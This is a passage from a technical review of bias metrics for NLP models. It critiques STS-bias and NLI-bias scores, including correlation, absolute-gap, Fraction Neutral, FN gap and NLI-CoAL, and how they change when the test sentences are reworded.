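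*Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) later used $D$ to study whether compressing a model into a smaller one changes its bias. The paper describes the test as a way to find out whether a model rates the stereotypical pair higher than the counter-stereotypical pair. But $D$ can't show this, because it would be the same if the model always rated the counter-stereotypical pair higher.

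Kaneko and colleagues also used the rating difference as their score. They report absolute values because, they say, STS-bias does not consider the direction of the bias. This is true only of their version. In the original, $r$ can fall below zero, as it sometimes did when Webster and colleagues overcorrected a model with gender-swapped text.

They also don't specify whether they take the absolute value before or after averaging, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model rates the nurse 0.3 closer to the woman in one template and 0.3 closer to the man in another. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.3, while averaging first gives 0.

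Taking absolute values before averaging means that random variation adds to the score. A neural network's ratings shift a little with almost any change of wording, including changes unrelated to gender. If the differences between the two ratings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, neither gender's sentences get higher ratings on average, but $D$ is still about 0.16. That is larger than some published scores for debiased models. Averaging the differences over a few hundred independent templates before taking the absolute value cancels nearly all of this noise.

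A control would show how much of $D$ is noise. Webster and colleagues ran one for DisCo by assigning names and nouns to random groups instead of genders, and the score fell to 0.0 or 0.1. The equivalent for STS-bias would compare two words of the same gender, such as "man" and "guy", and measure how far apart the ratings are. Only the part of $D$ beyond that level would be good evidence of a gender effect.

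### How the two scores can reverse a ranking

The correlation and the average size can put models in opposite order. Take three occupations in which women make up 90%, 50% and 10% of the workers, and two invented models that rate similarity from 0 to 5:

| Women's share | Gap in model A | Gap in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.6 |
| **Correlation $r$** | **1** | **0** |
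| **Average size of the gap** | **0.027** | **0.57** |

Model A's gaps correlate perfectly with the share of women in each occupation, but they are tiny. It would look as biased as a model can be if measured by $r$, but almost free of bias if measured by the average size of its gaps. Model B places every occupation at least half a point closer to the woman, but its $r$ is 0 because the gap is no larger for jobs with many women than for jobs with few.

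$r$ stays the same if every gap grows by the same amount or if all of them shrink in proportion, so it would not detect a model that treats men as the default and places all 60 occupations closer to "man" by the same margin. The average size of the gaps would reveal that bias, but it can't separate a stereotype about nurses from a general preference for one gendered word. Researchers need both numbers, and preferably the signed gap for each occupation, to tell which kind of model they have.

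Something similar has happened with real models. Webster and colleagues released two versions of BERT Large meant to have weaker gendered correlations, one trained on gender-swapped text and one with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). They measured an $r$ of 0.06 for the gender-swapped version and 0.43 for the dropout version, against 0.56 for the ordinary model. When Lauscher and colleagues measured $D$ for the released models, the two were much more alike, at 0.087 and 0.118. The groups fine-tuned the models separately, so the choice of score may not explain the whole difference, but the two papers give quite different impressions of the dropout model.

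### More identities, and other kinds of group

Dropping the labour statistics made it easier to extend the test beyond two genders. Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, used seven identities, which they list as "male, female, non-binary, and LGBT" (the total is seven if each letter of LGBT counts separately). Every template and occupation now gives seven ratings, $s_1$ to $s_7$, and the score is the average absolute difference over all possible pairs of identities:

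$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|$$

With only two identities, the formula reduces to $D$. With $k = 7$ identities there are 21 pairs, and only one compares "man" with "woman", so $\Delta$ depends mostly on the other pairs. If a model gave six identities the same rating and the seventh a rating 0.7 lower, six pairs would differ and $\Delta$ would be 0.2, even if "man" and "woman" had equal ratings.

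The larger set also weakens the case for equal ratings. "Man" and "woman" add about the same amount of information to a sentence, but a word such as "lesbian" or "transgender" adds a detail that the sentence about the nurse lacks. A human rater might reasonably find those two sentences a little less alike. Some of the difference in ratings would then be a correct judgement of similarity rather than an association with an occupation.

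For race and religion, Jain and colleagues used templates that Dev and colleagues had written for entailment tests instead of STS-B sentences. Each pair has one sentence whose subject is a person of a certain race or religion and another whose subject is a person with a flattering or unflattering trait, such as "brilliant" or "arrogant". To give an example with an invented action, the model might rate how similar "The Hindu person bought a car" is to "The arrogant person bought a car". The race set covers 10 terms and has roughly 690,000 sentence pairs, and the religion set covers 11 terms and has roughly 760,000. The researchers drew 16,384 pairs from these to keep the computation manageable.

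The original score would not work here, because there are no official statistics on the percentage of arrogant people in each religion. But losing the direction of the bias is more serious than it was with occupations, because most people would want to know whether the model puts a given religion closer to "arrogant" or to "brilliant". A high $\Delta$ shows only that the model treats religions differently.

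BERT scored 0.18 for gender, 0.09 for race and 0.07 for religion. The templates and comparison words differ as well as the groups, so we can't conclude from these scores that BERT is less biased about religion than about gender.

Jain and colleagues also made a multilingual version by machine translation into French, Italian, Hindi, Tamil, Marathi, Swahili and Gujarati. Native speakers checked the translations in every language except French and Italian. Even a correct translation can cause problems, because French and Italian have separate words for a male and a female nurse, and in Hindi the verb often shows the subject's gender. The translator has to choose a gender for the nurse, and a gap between the ratings may then reflect only that choice.

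### Rewarding a model that rates everything alike

Jain and colleagues point out an easy way to get a perfect $\Delta$, which is to give every sentence pair the same rating. Some of their debiased models had moved in that direction. One had extra layers trained on gender-swapped text, and its $\Delta$ for gender was 0.09, half that of ordinary BERT. The researchers then had both models compare "A man is flying a plane" and "A woman is flying a plane" with an unrelated sentence about a train crash:

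| Model | Rating with "man" | Rating with "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.25 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| Debiased for gender | 3.16 | 3.19 | 0.03 |

The debiased model treats men and women almost equally, but it rates unrelated sentences above 3 on a scale where 0 means no overlap. Its ratings of ordinary STS-B pairs correlate with human ratings at 0.66, compared with 0.78 for BERT.

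To prevent such models from looking good, Jain and colleagues combine accuracy and equal treatment in a score they call "useful fairness":

$$\Psi = \rho \, (1 - \Delta)$$

$\rho$ is the correlation with human ratings on STS-B. The published formula also includes a constant, which is set to 1. Averaged over gender, race and religion, BERT's $\Delta$ is 0.11, so its $\Psi$ is 0.78 × 0.89, or 0.69. The model debiased for gender gets 0.60, so the combined score correctly ranks it below BERT.

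This only partly closes the loophole, because a correlation doesn't change when all of a model's ratings move proportionally closer to their average. If a developer halved the spread of the ratings in this way, $\rho$ would stay the same and $\Delta$ would fall by half, so $\Psi$ would rise even though the model had not improved. Dividing $\Delta$ by the standard deviation of the model's ratings on ordinary pairs would fix this. The score would also no longer depend on whether a group rates similarity from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 1.

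Tests that compare vectors directly can have the same weakness. In the 2026 audit of encoders for recruitment, Yadav used 99,000 online biographies from 28 professions instead of templates. Within each profession, Yadav computed the average cosine between the men's and the women's biographies and counted a higher average as less bias. Real biographies are closer to what recruitment software handles than "A nurse is walking". But an encoder that gave all biographies nearly the same vector would score very well, and a profession with varied work could look biased even if gender made no difference. Comparing the result with the average cosine between two men's biographies, and between two women's, would help separate these cases.

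### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Kaneko and colleagues report that the original STS-bias dataset is not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. That description leaves several choices open. One is which words count as gendered, which determines how many templates remain. They used a word list from an earlier project on gender-neutral word vectors. Another is whether to write "A engineer" or correct the article.

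The published sizes suggest that the versions differ. Lauscher and colleagues report 16,980 pairs. Hessenthaler and colleagues, who include Lauscher, explain that each of the 16,980 items consists of two sentence pairs, one with "man" and one with "woman". With 60 occupations, that makes 283 templates, which is more than the 276 of Webster and colleagues and so fits neither reading of their number. Jain and colleagues report 16,980 groups of seven and probably started from the same templates.

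*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* changes the basic idea of the test by describing the dataset as pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered terms and otherwise mean the same. A researcher following that description might compare "A man is walking" with "A woman is walking" and leave out the occupations that the original test includes.

Fine-tuning also differs between the papers. Hessenthaler and colleagues trained their models to output a number and penalised the squared error. Kaneko and colleagues describe a layer that assigns probabilities to labels, trained with a classification loss. Webster and colleagues averaged results over five training runs, and Hessenthaler and colleagues used three.

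For BERT alone, published results therefore include an $r$ of 0.59 for the Base model, a $D$ of 0.313 and a $\Delta$ of 0.18. Jain and colleagues averaged over more identities, so the drop from 0.313 to 0.18 is not evidence that BERT became less biased between 2021 and 2024. Their BERT also agreed less with human ratings, at 0.78 against 0.89 for Lauscher and colleagues, so the fine-tuned models probably differed too. Comparisons between models within one paper avoid most of these problems, because all the models are tested on the same sentences and scored with the same formula. If researchers published their templates and the 60 signed gaps for each model, others could calculate the correlation and the size of the average gaps themselves.

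## How does textual entailment reveal bias, and which errors count?

The right answer in NLI-bias is always neutral, so a model can err by choosing either entailment or contradiction. Suppose the premise is "The nurse ate a bagel" and the hypothesis is "The woman ate a bagel". A model that chooses entailment has treated the nurse as a woman, in line with the stereotype. Choosing contradiction is also a mistake, but the stereotype doesn't explain it. Researchers have scored entailment tests for bias in several ways, largely because they disagree about which of these mistakes to count.

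### Generating two million neutral pairs

Dev and colleagues generated the sentences in NLI-bias with a program that fills one template, "The subject verb a/an object", from lists of words. In each pair, the subject is an occupation in the premise and a gendered word in the hypothesis, while the verb and object stay the same. The lists contain 164 occupations, 27 verbs (such as "ate", "bought" and "can afford"), 184 objects and three gendered pairs: man and woman, guy and girl, gentleman and lady. They removed occupations that reveal a person's gender, such as "nun" and "salesman", so that "neutral" would be the correct label for every pair.

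All possible combinations of these words would give almost 4.9 million pairs. Dev and colleagues report over two million, probably because their program gave each verb only suitable objects. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Dev, 2020) describes this step for a companion test, where it prevents sentences like "The man ate a car". Some odd sentences remain in NLI-bias, such as "The mechanic can afford a pig".

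Dev and colleagues used an existing NLI dataset, SNLI, only to train their three models: one built on GloVe's word vectors, one built on ELMo's, and a fine-tuned BERT Base. They tested the models on the generated sentences, which differ a good deal from SNLI's photo captions. A hypothesis in NLI-bias changes only the subject of the premise, whereas the neutral example in the SNLI instructions adds a detail that might be true.

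### Three ways to score neutrality

For pair $i$ out of $M$ pairs, let $e_i$, $n_i$ and $c_i$ be the probabilities that the model gives to entailment, neutral and contradiction. Net Neutral (NN) is the average probability of neutral:

$$\text{NN} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i$$

Fraction Neutral (FN) is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable label:

$$\text{FN} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big[n_i = \max(e_i, n_i, c_i)\big]$$

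The threshold score T:τ is the share of pairs for which the probability of neutral is above a chosen level τ. Dev and colleagues use 0.5 and 0.7. All three scores are 1 for a model that assigns neutral a probability of 1 on every pair.

In the example of the driver and the cabinet, the GloVe model gave neutral a probability of 0.238 when the hypothesis was about a man and 0.306 when it was about a woman. NN for these two pairs is 0.272, but FN is 0 because another label was more probable both times. Conversely, a model that gave neutral 0.34 and the other labels 0.33 each would have an FN of 1 but an NN of only 0.34. Both threshold scores would be 0 because of the model's low confidence.

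The results for gender and occupation were as follows:

| Score | BERT | ELMo | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Neutral | 0.421 | 0.417 | 0.387 |
| Fraction Neutral | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.394 |
| T:0.5 | 0.374 | 0.303 | 0.324 |
| T:0.7 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 0.114 |

Picking labels at random would give an FN of about 0.333, so all three models did only slightly better than chance. Their FN scores are practically equal, but the stricter threshold separates them. BERT's probability for neutral exceeded that threshold in 21% of the pairs, and ELMo's in only 6%.

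The tests for nationality and religion use descriptions of character instead of occupations. The premise might be "The evil person crashed a car" and the hypothesis "The French person crashed a car". With 26 such descriptions, 32 nationalities, 27 verbs and 95 objects, the nationality test has 2,134,080 pairs. The religion test has 17 religious groups and 1,133,730 pairs. Dev and colleagues ran these tests on GloVe and ELMo only:

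| Test and model | NN | FN | T:0.5 | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, GloVe | 0.713 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.654 |
| Nationality, ELMo | 0.698 | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.597 |
| Religion, GloVe | 0.710 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.636 |
| Religion, ELMo | 0.635 | 0.651 | 0.700 | 0.524 |

Three of these rows must contain an error. If neutral has a probability above 0.5, it is the most probable label, so T:0.5 cannot be higher than FN, yet it is higher in every row except ELMo's for nationality. The errors look small, and the models clearly chose neutral much more often than in the gender test. Dev and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are less biased about nationality than about gender, because the word lists are so different.

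Their most extreme examples also show why the number of wrong answers is a poor measure of stereotyping. The GloVe model was 97% sure that a dishonest person swapping a cap entailed a Muslim person swapping a cap, which looks like prejudice. It was also at least 92% sure of a contradiction when the second sentence replaced an evil person with a Canadian, and when it replaced a smart person with a Canadian. No single opinion of Canadians explains both of these errors, yet each lowers FN as much as the first example does.

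### Biased answers or ordinary mistakes?

Dev and colleagues considered the objection that their test only detects a model's ordinary errors. They replied that the models label almost 90% of SNLI's own test pairs correctly, so an FN near 0.4 is far below their normal performance. This shows that the generated pairs are unusually hard for the models, but not that gender is the reason. Unfamiliar sentences could also lower FN, as could a tendency to treat a changed subject as a contradiction.

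Their second reply rests on a control experiment in which they removed a random direction from the models' word vectors and reported little change. GloVe's FN did change little, from 0.394 to 0.405. But when they removed a random direction from BERT before fine-tuning, its FN fell from 0.397 to 0.296, so a change unrelated to gender can evidently alter BERT's score by a quarter.

A better control would replace the gendered word with one that says nothing about gender. The correct label for "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The tourist ate a bagel" is also neutral. If a model predicted neutral just as rarely for pairs like this, its low FN on NLI-bias would not be evidence of gender bias.

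Dev later built the companion test, the sentence inference retention test (SIRT), to check whether models keep legitimate gender information after debiasing. It uses the same kind of template, but the right answer is never neutral. "The lady bought a bagel" entails "The woman bought a bagel" and contradicts "The man bought a bagel". Before debiasing, a GloVe model got 97% of the entailments and 89% of the contradictions right, and RoBERTa got 99% and 98%. The models can therefore handle gendered words in short sentences. But a model that rarely answered neutral would also do well on SIRT, and it would do badly on NLI-bias even without stereotypes.

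SIRT does help with the opposite problem. A model that answers neutral to everything gets a perfect score on NLI-bias but would score 0 on SIRT, so using NLI-bias and SIRT together can expose it. STS-bias has a similar weakness, since a model that gives every pair the same rating gets a perfect score for equal treatment.

The training data has a dramatic effect on FN. In her dissertation, Dev trained the same kinds of model on either SNLI or MNLI:

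| Model | FN after training on SNLI | FN after training on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.296 | 0.004 |
| RoBERTa | 0.329 | 0.002 |

Dev concluded that MNLI carries significantly more gender bias than SNLI and used SNLI for her other experiments. But after training on MNLI, the models labeled fewer than 1% of pairs neutral, even though the pairs include both genders and occupations with no strong stereotype. A stereotype should make a model treat nurses differently from mechanics, or women from men. The lack of neutral labels across all these pairs suggests that the models generally fail on this kind of sentence, and FN does not show whether they are also biased.

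In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues prompted two of Meta's Llama language models with NLI-bias pairs, without fine-tuning. The average probability of neutral was 81.8% for Llama-3.1 but 0.3% for Llama-3.2, which gave contradiction 77.0% and entailment 22.7%. Lin and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.2 could hardly do the task and focused on Llama-3.1, whereas Dev had treated a similarly low figure for RoBERTa as bias. The share of neutral answers alone is not enough to establish either interpretation.

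(Lin and colleagues also used only the first 1,000 pairs of the dataset. If the program wrote the pairs in the order of its word lists, those 1,000 may cover very few occupations.)

Training data could produce such failures without any stereotype about work. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that when people or language models write a contradiction for an NLI dataset, they sometimes simply change the subject's gender. A model trained on such examples could learn that replacing the subject with "man" or "woman" signals contradiction. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that NLI-bias scores may reflect such quirks of NLI datasets more than social bias.

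Training time also affects NLI-bias scores. He et al. kept the encoder fixed and trained only a final layer on SNLI. BERT's score started high and dropped noticeably as training continued. A high score may therefore come from a model that has not yet learned to recognise entailment and contradiction.

### Comparing women with men: the FN gap

One way to deal with general failures is to compare the two genders, since a failure unrelated to gender should affect both equally. Kaneko and colleagues compute FN separately for pairs with female words and pairs with male words, and use the difference as the bias score:

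$$\text{FN gap} = \left| \text{FN}_{\text{female}} - \text{FN}_{\text{male}} \right|$$

They attribute this score to Dev and colleagues, whose published tables pool the two genders. The ideal value changes from 1 for the original score to 0 for the gap, and a model can reach 0 without ever answering neutral.

The example of the driver exposes a serious weakness. The GloVe model gave these probabilities:

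| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

The model's answers imply that the driver is a man and not a woman, which is a very clear case of the stereotype. But neither answer is neutral, so FN is 0 for both the man and the woman, and the gap is also 0. Measured by the gap, the model shows no bias, whereas the original FN at least counts both answers as failures.

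Using the average probability of neutral instead of the top label would barely help, because that average differs by only 0.068, while the probability of entailment differs by 0.457. Most of the information about gender is in the entailment and contradiction labels, which the FN gap ignores.

Stereotypes about different jobs can also cancel out. Suppose a model answers neutral when "nurse" is replaced with "woman" but contradiction when it is replaced with "man", and does the reverse for "mechanic". Women and men then each get one neutral answer out of two, and the gap is again 0. The FN gap does detect a model that makes more mistakes with one gender's words across all occupations. For example, a model that always answered neutral for "man" and contradiction for "woman" would have the maximum gap of 1. That is also bias, but it is different from associating particular jobs with particular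 genders.

When a model rarely answers neutral, the gap between female and male pairs must also be small. With equal numbers of each, the gap can be at most twice the overall fraction of neutral answers (FN). Dev measured an FN of 0.002 for RoBERTa after training on MNLI, so the largest possible gap was 0.004, however biased the model was. Kaneko and colleagues also trained their models on MNLI. If those models behaved like Dev's, their gaps were small mainly because neutral answers were rare.

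### Leaving out the neutral label

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, instead compared women and men using a contrast test with premises taken from SNLI, MNLI and two other datasets. Each premise had to mention one of 38 occupations, half classed as male and half as female, and contain no names or gendered words. When an occupation had too few sentences, they adapted some from another, for example by changing "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park" to a sentence about a teacher.

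The hypotheses came from templates such as "This text speaks of a [gender] profession", with "male" or "female" in the gap. Sharma and colleagues then discarded the model's neutral score and rescaled the entailment and contradiction scores to add up to 1. Their main measure, ΔP, is the average absolute difference between the entailment probabilities for the female and male hypotheses. Another measure, B, is the percentage of premises for which the hypothesis that matches the stereotype gets the higher probability. The table shows both as percentages, for premises from the same dataset as the training data.

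| Model | ΔP, trained on SNLI | ΔP, trained on MNLI | B, trained on SNLI | B, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.0 | 24.1 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa | 27.2 | 21.9 | 77.8 | 65.1 |
| BART | 34.9 | 16.3 | 74.0 | 66.8 |

Sharma and colleagues concluded that training on SNLI leads to more bias than training on MNLI, while Dev had concluded the opposite. The two tests use different sentences and score the answers differently. Dev's score counts every answer that is not neutral, while ΔP ignores neutral answers and compares the genders, so the choice of dataset affects the two scores in different ways. A developer looking for the less biased training set would therefore choose differently depending on the test, even though both are meant to detect gender bias through entailment.

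Discarding the neutral class can make a correct answer of neutral look biased. Suppose a model gives neutral a probability of 0.98 for both the "female" and "male" hypotheses. For "female", it gives entailment 0.015 and contradiction 0.005, and for "male" it gives the reverse. When these two classes are rescaled to sum to 1, the entailment probabilities become 0.75 for "female" and 0.25 for "male", so ΔP is 50 percentage points.

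The hypotheses are also less clear than those in NLI-bias. For example, "This text speaks of a female profession" describes the job rather than the person. Because most nurses are women, a reader could reasonably judge that a sentence about a nurse entails this hypothesis without assuming anything about that nurse's gender.

B has the advantage of showing the direction of bias, particularly when Sharma and colleagues split it by occupation. BERT trained on SNLI favoured the stereotypical hypothesis for 98% of the premises about male-dominated jobs but only 37% of those about female-dominated jobs, so it tended to favour "male" for both. RoBERTa's figures were 83% and 71%, which fit a stereotype about occupations much better. The overall B values, 70.1 for BERT and 77.8 for RoBERTa, don't show this difference.

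### Sorting the wrong answers

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, kept all three labels and asked which wrong answer a stereotype would predict. Their method, NLI-CoAL (for "considering all labels"), divides the pairs into three sets:

| Set | Example premise | Example hypothesis | Answer that counts as biased |
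|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical | The nurse is playing tennis | The woman is playing tennis | Entailment |
| Anti-stereotypical | The nurse is playing tennis | The man is playing tennis | Contradiction |
| Non-stereotypical | The accountant is playing tennis | The man is playing tennis | Entailment or contradiction |

The sentences come from human-written image captions. The researchers picked captions containing either "man" or "woman" but not both, and replaced that word with an occupation to make the premise. They sorted 271 occupations into the three groups using stereotype scores from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). With ten captions and two gendered words per occupation, the English test has 5,420 pairs. That is far fewer than Dev's two million, but the sentences are more natural.

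Natural captions can reveal the gender that the test assumes is unstated. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), which tests large language models on this type of pair, quotes a premise that begins "the nanny makes a face as she sits". The hypothesis replaces the nanny with a man. Because "she" indicates that the nanny is female, a model could choose contradiction by understanding the pronoun. The paper still treats contradiction as a biased answer, on the assumption that the premise gives no information about gender. Webster and colleagues excluded sentences with such pronouns from STS-bias. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their captions and give the example of a man with a white beard.

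The NLI-CoAL score is the average of three proportions:

$$s = \frac{e_p + c_a + (1 - n_n)}{3}$$

Here $e_p$ is the share of pro-stereotypical pairs the model labels entailment, $c_a$ is the share of anti-stereotypical pairs it labels contradiction, and $n_n$ is the share of non-stereotypical pairs it labels neutral. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. BERT Large labelled 63.5% of the pro-stereotypical pairs entailment and 75.2% of the anti-stereotypical pairs contradiction. It labelled 44.1% of the non-stereotypical pairs neutral, so the third term is 0.559. Its score is (0.635 + 0.752 + 0.559) / 3, or 0.649.

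The researchers subtracted Fraction Neutral (FN) from 1 to compare it with this measure, so a higher score means more bias in both columns. All five English models had been fine-tuned on SNLI.

| Model | $e_p$ | $c_a$ | $1 - n_n$ | NLI-CoAL | 1 − FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.840 | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| BERT Large | 0.635 | 0.752 | 0.559 | 0.649 | 0.618 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.910 | 0.430 | 0.544 | 0.628 | 0.601 |
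| BERT Base | 0.821 | 0.501 | 0.541 | 0.621 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa Base | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.329 | 0.464 | 0.413 |

The two scores rank the English models in the same order, so switching to NLI-CoAL would not change a developer's choice among them. The separate proportions for each type of error are more informative than either overall score. RoBERTa Large almost always labelled stereotypical pairs, such as a nurse and a woman, as entailment, but labelled anti-stereotypical pairs as contradiction less than half the time. BERT Large made the contradiction error more often than the entailment error.

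These proportions are also the best evidence that the mistakes involve stereotypes. BERT Large chose entailment for 63.5% of the pro-stereotypical pairs and only 1.3% of the anti-stereotypical ones, a difference that general trouble with unfamiliar sentences would not produce. However, the model also failed to choose neutral for 56% of the pairs whose occupations have no strong stereotype, so much of what FN counts as bias occurs even without a strong stereotype about the job.

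### Checking the score on models with planted bias

Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested whether their score could rank models whose bias they already knew. They took BERT Base models that had learned NLI and trained them further on datasets in which half the labels were deliberately wrong. The correctly labeled half consisted of non-stereotypical pairs, labeled neutral. In the other half, some labels followed the stereotype (entailment for the nurse and the woman) and the rest reversed it (contradiction for the same pair). Across the datasets, they raised the share of wrong labels that followed the stereotype, called the bias rate, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

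A good measure should rise with the bias rate. The researchers measured this with Pearson's correlation:

| Language | NLI-CoAL | Fraction Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.999 | −0.263 |
| Japanese | 1.000 | No correlation, as the score never changed |
| Chinese | 0.997 | −0.535 |

FN scores hardly changed from one bias rate to the next, so tiny fluctuations could have produced the negative correlations. These correlations therefore don't mean that FN ranks biased models in reverse.

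The design of the experiment explains both columns. The researchers used ten occupations for each of the three groups, always gave each occupation the same type of label, and then tested the models on those same occupations. A model that memorised the labels would answer neutral in exactly a third of the test pairs at every bias rate, so FN could not vary. Its NLI-CoAL score would be two-thirds of the bias rate, which gives a correlation of exactly 1.

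Anantaprayoon and colleagues admit that the check may be too easy, because it uses few words and sentence patterns, and that it may not reflect real training data or models. They still consider it enough to show that their score excludes unbiased mistakes better than FN does. That is fair for the kind of mistake they introduced, but calling those mistakes unbiased is questionable. At a bias rate of 0, the model learns that nurses are men and mechanics are women, which is a gender bias in the opposite direction. NLI-CoAL gives such a model a lower score than it gives a model that makes mistakes at random.

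### When a model contradicts everything

The Chinese models that the researchers tested without planted labels made a different kind of mistake. The largest, a version of RoBERTa Large, labeled nearly every pair a contradiction, whatever the occupation and gender: 94.3% of the pro-stereotypical pairs, 96.8% of the anti-stereotypical pairs and 92.0% of the non-stereotypical pairs. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little about gendered inferences because its Chinese training data contained relatively few gendered words.

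FN is badly misleading for this model. The model's reversed FN score is 0.938, far above any of the English models, although its answers show almost no difference between women and men. Anantaprayoon and colleagues present the case as an advantage of NLI-CoAL, which gives the model 0.634. But BERT Large, which has clear stereotypes, gets almost the same NLI-CoAL score, 0.649. They recognised the problem from the label proportions and could not have found it from their final score.

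The five hypothetical models in the table help show why. The table assumes that the three sets are the same size and that each occupation appears with both genders.

| Model's behaviour | FN | FN gap | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows every stereotype, otherwise neutral | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Reverses every stereotype, otherwise neutral | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
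| Always answers entailment | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Always answers contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The FN gap is 0 for all five models. The last two models, whose answers do not depend on gender, get the worst FN score. NLI-CoAL does not distinguish them from the model that follows every stereotype, because a constant answer matches the biased answer in two of the three sets.

Subtracting the results for one set of pairs from those for the other would distinguish a model that uses stereotypes from one that always gives the same answer. A model that uses stereotypes should choose entailment more often for pro-stereotypical pairs and contradiction more often for anti-stereotypical pairs. The differences for entailment and contradiction are 0.622 and 0.715 for BERT Large, and 0.006 and 0.025 for the Chinese model. Both would be 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and negative for one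 that reverses the stereotypes.

Even with such a score, researchers would have to decide whether the two kinds of wrong answer are equally bad. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025), which uses harmful claims about LGBTQ+ people as hypotheses, treats contradiction as less bad than entailment. That ranking makes sense for insults but not for occupations, where labeling "The woman owns a cabinet" a contradiction implies that the driver cannot be a woman.

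## Do the scores survive rewording of the test sentences?

Dev and colleagues generated all two million gender pairs in NLI-bias from one template, which allows "A nurse bought a coat" but not "A coat was bought by a nurse." The two sentences mean the same thing, and neither gives the nurse's gender. Anyone who treats an NLI-bias score as a fact about a model assumes that the score won't change if the test sentences are reworded in ways that preserve their meaning and the correct answer. Two groups of researchers have tested this assumption on NLI-bias, and it failed both times.

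### Negated verbs, extra clauses and shorter word lists

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, changed the sentences in two ways. They either negated the verb, so that "The doctor bought a bagel" became "The doctor did not buy a bagel", or added a clause, as in "The doctor, who came in the afternoon, bought a coat". They made the same change to the premise and the hypothesis, so neutral was still the right answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled neutral.

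| Model | Original sentences | Added clause | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.32 | 60.84 | 62.63 |
| ALBERT | 44.81 | 60.85 | 45.76 |
| ELMo | 41.64 | 40.43 | 13.40 |
| RoBERTa Large | 16.81 | 15.69 | 10.45 |
| RoBERTa Base | 15.25 | 30.26 | 20.04 |

A higher percentage means less bias, so negation made the ELMo model look much more biased. Selvam and colleagues describe its fall from 41.64 to 13.40 as a drastic reduction in measured bias, which contradicts their own definition of the score. (They make a similar slip with Winogender, where a higher number means more bias. Adding an adjective after the occupation raised one model's score from 15.41 to 25.45, and they call this 10% less bias.)

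The ELMo model leads RoBERTa Base by 26 percentage points on the original sentences but trails it by nearly 7 after negation. The rest of the ranking is steadier. Each rewording reversed the order of only two of the ten pairs of models, and one of those reversals, between ALBERT and DistilRoBERTa, comes from a difference of 0.01 points.

Negation reverses the meaning of the sentence about the doctor and leaves only the correct answer unchanged, so it is a harsher test than the assumption requires. It may also trigger a habit unrelated to gender. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* lists "contradiction-word bias" among the structural problems of NLI. Crowd workers often wrote a contradiction by adding "not" to the hypothesis, so models learn to associate the word with that label. If the ELMo model did this, its FN could fall equally for men and women. Selvam and colleagues report one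 figure for both genders, so their results don't show whether the stereotype became stronger.

In another experiment, Selvam and colleagues kept the sentences the same but shortened the list of 164 occupations. They drew a random 10% of the list, about 16 occupations, scored all five models on the resulting test, and repeated this 100 times. The scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo model varied so much that their ranges overlapped considerably. They conclude that the ranking varies a lot with the sample. The overlap doesn't quite show this, because all the models were tested on the same occupations in each trial. If a difficult sample lowers every model's score, the ranges can overlap even though the order stays the same. Counting the trials in which two models changed places would show how often the ranking changed. The full list is also more reliable than a tenth of it. The spread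 narrowed with larger samples, and the sampling error with 164 occupations should be about a third of the error with 16.

### From active to passive

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote three variants of the NLI-bias template by hand, one in the passive, one in the present tense, and one with "the" in place of "a". They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on 80,000 pairs from SNLI and subtracted its FN for male words from its FN for female words. The model chose neutral less often for women with the original template (a difference of −0.114) but less often for men with the passive version (0.175).

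The passive result is better evidence against the assumption than the negation result, because the passive keeps the meaning of the sentence. A difficulty with passive sentences that affected both genders equally also could not have reversed the sign. The FN gap that Kaneko and colleagues use ignores the sign, so it would show only a rise from 0.114 to 0.175, not the reversal.

The average difference over the three rewordings was 0.028, which Seshadri and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. But positive and negative differences cancel out in an average. The passive rewording gave a difference further from zero than the original sentences did, and the other two rewordings must have averaged about −0.05 to bring the overall average down to 0.028.

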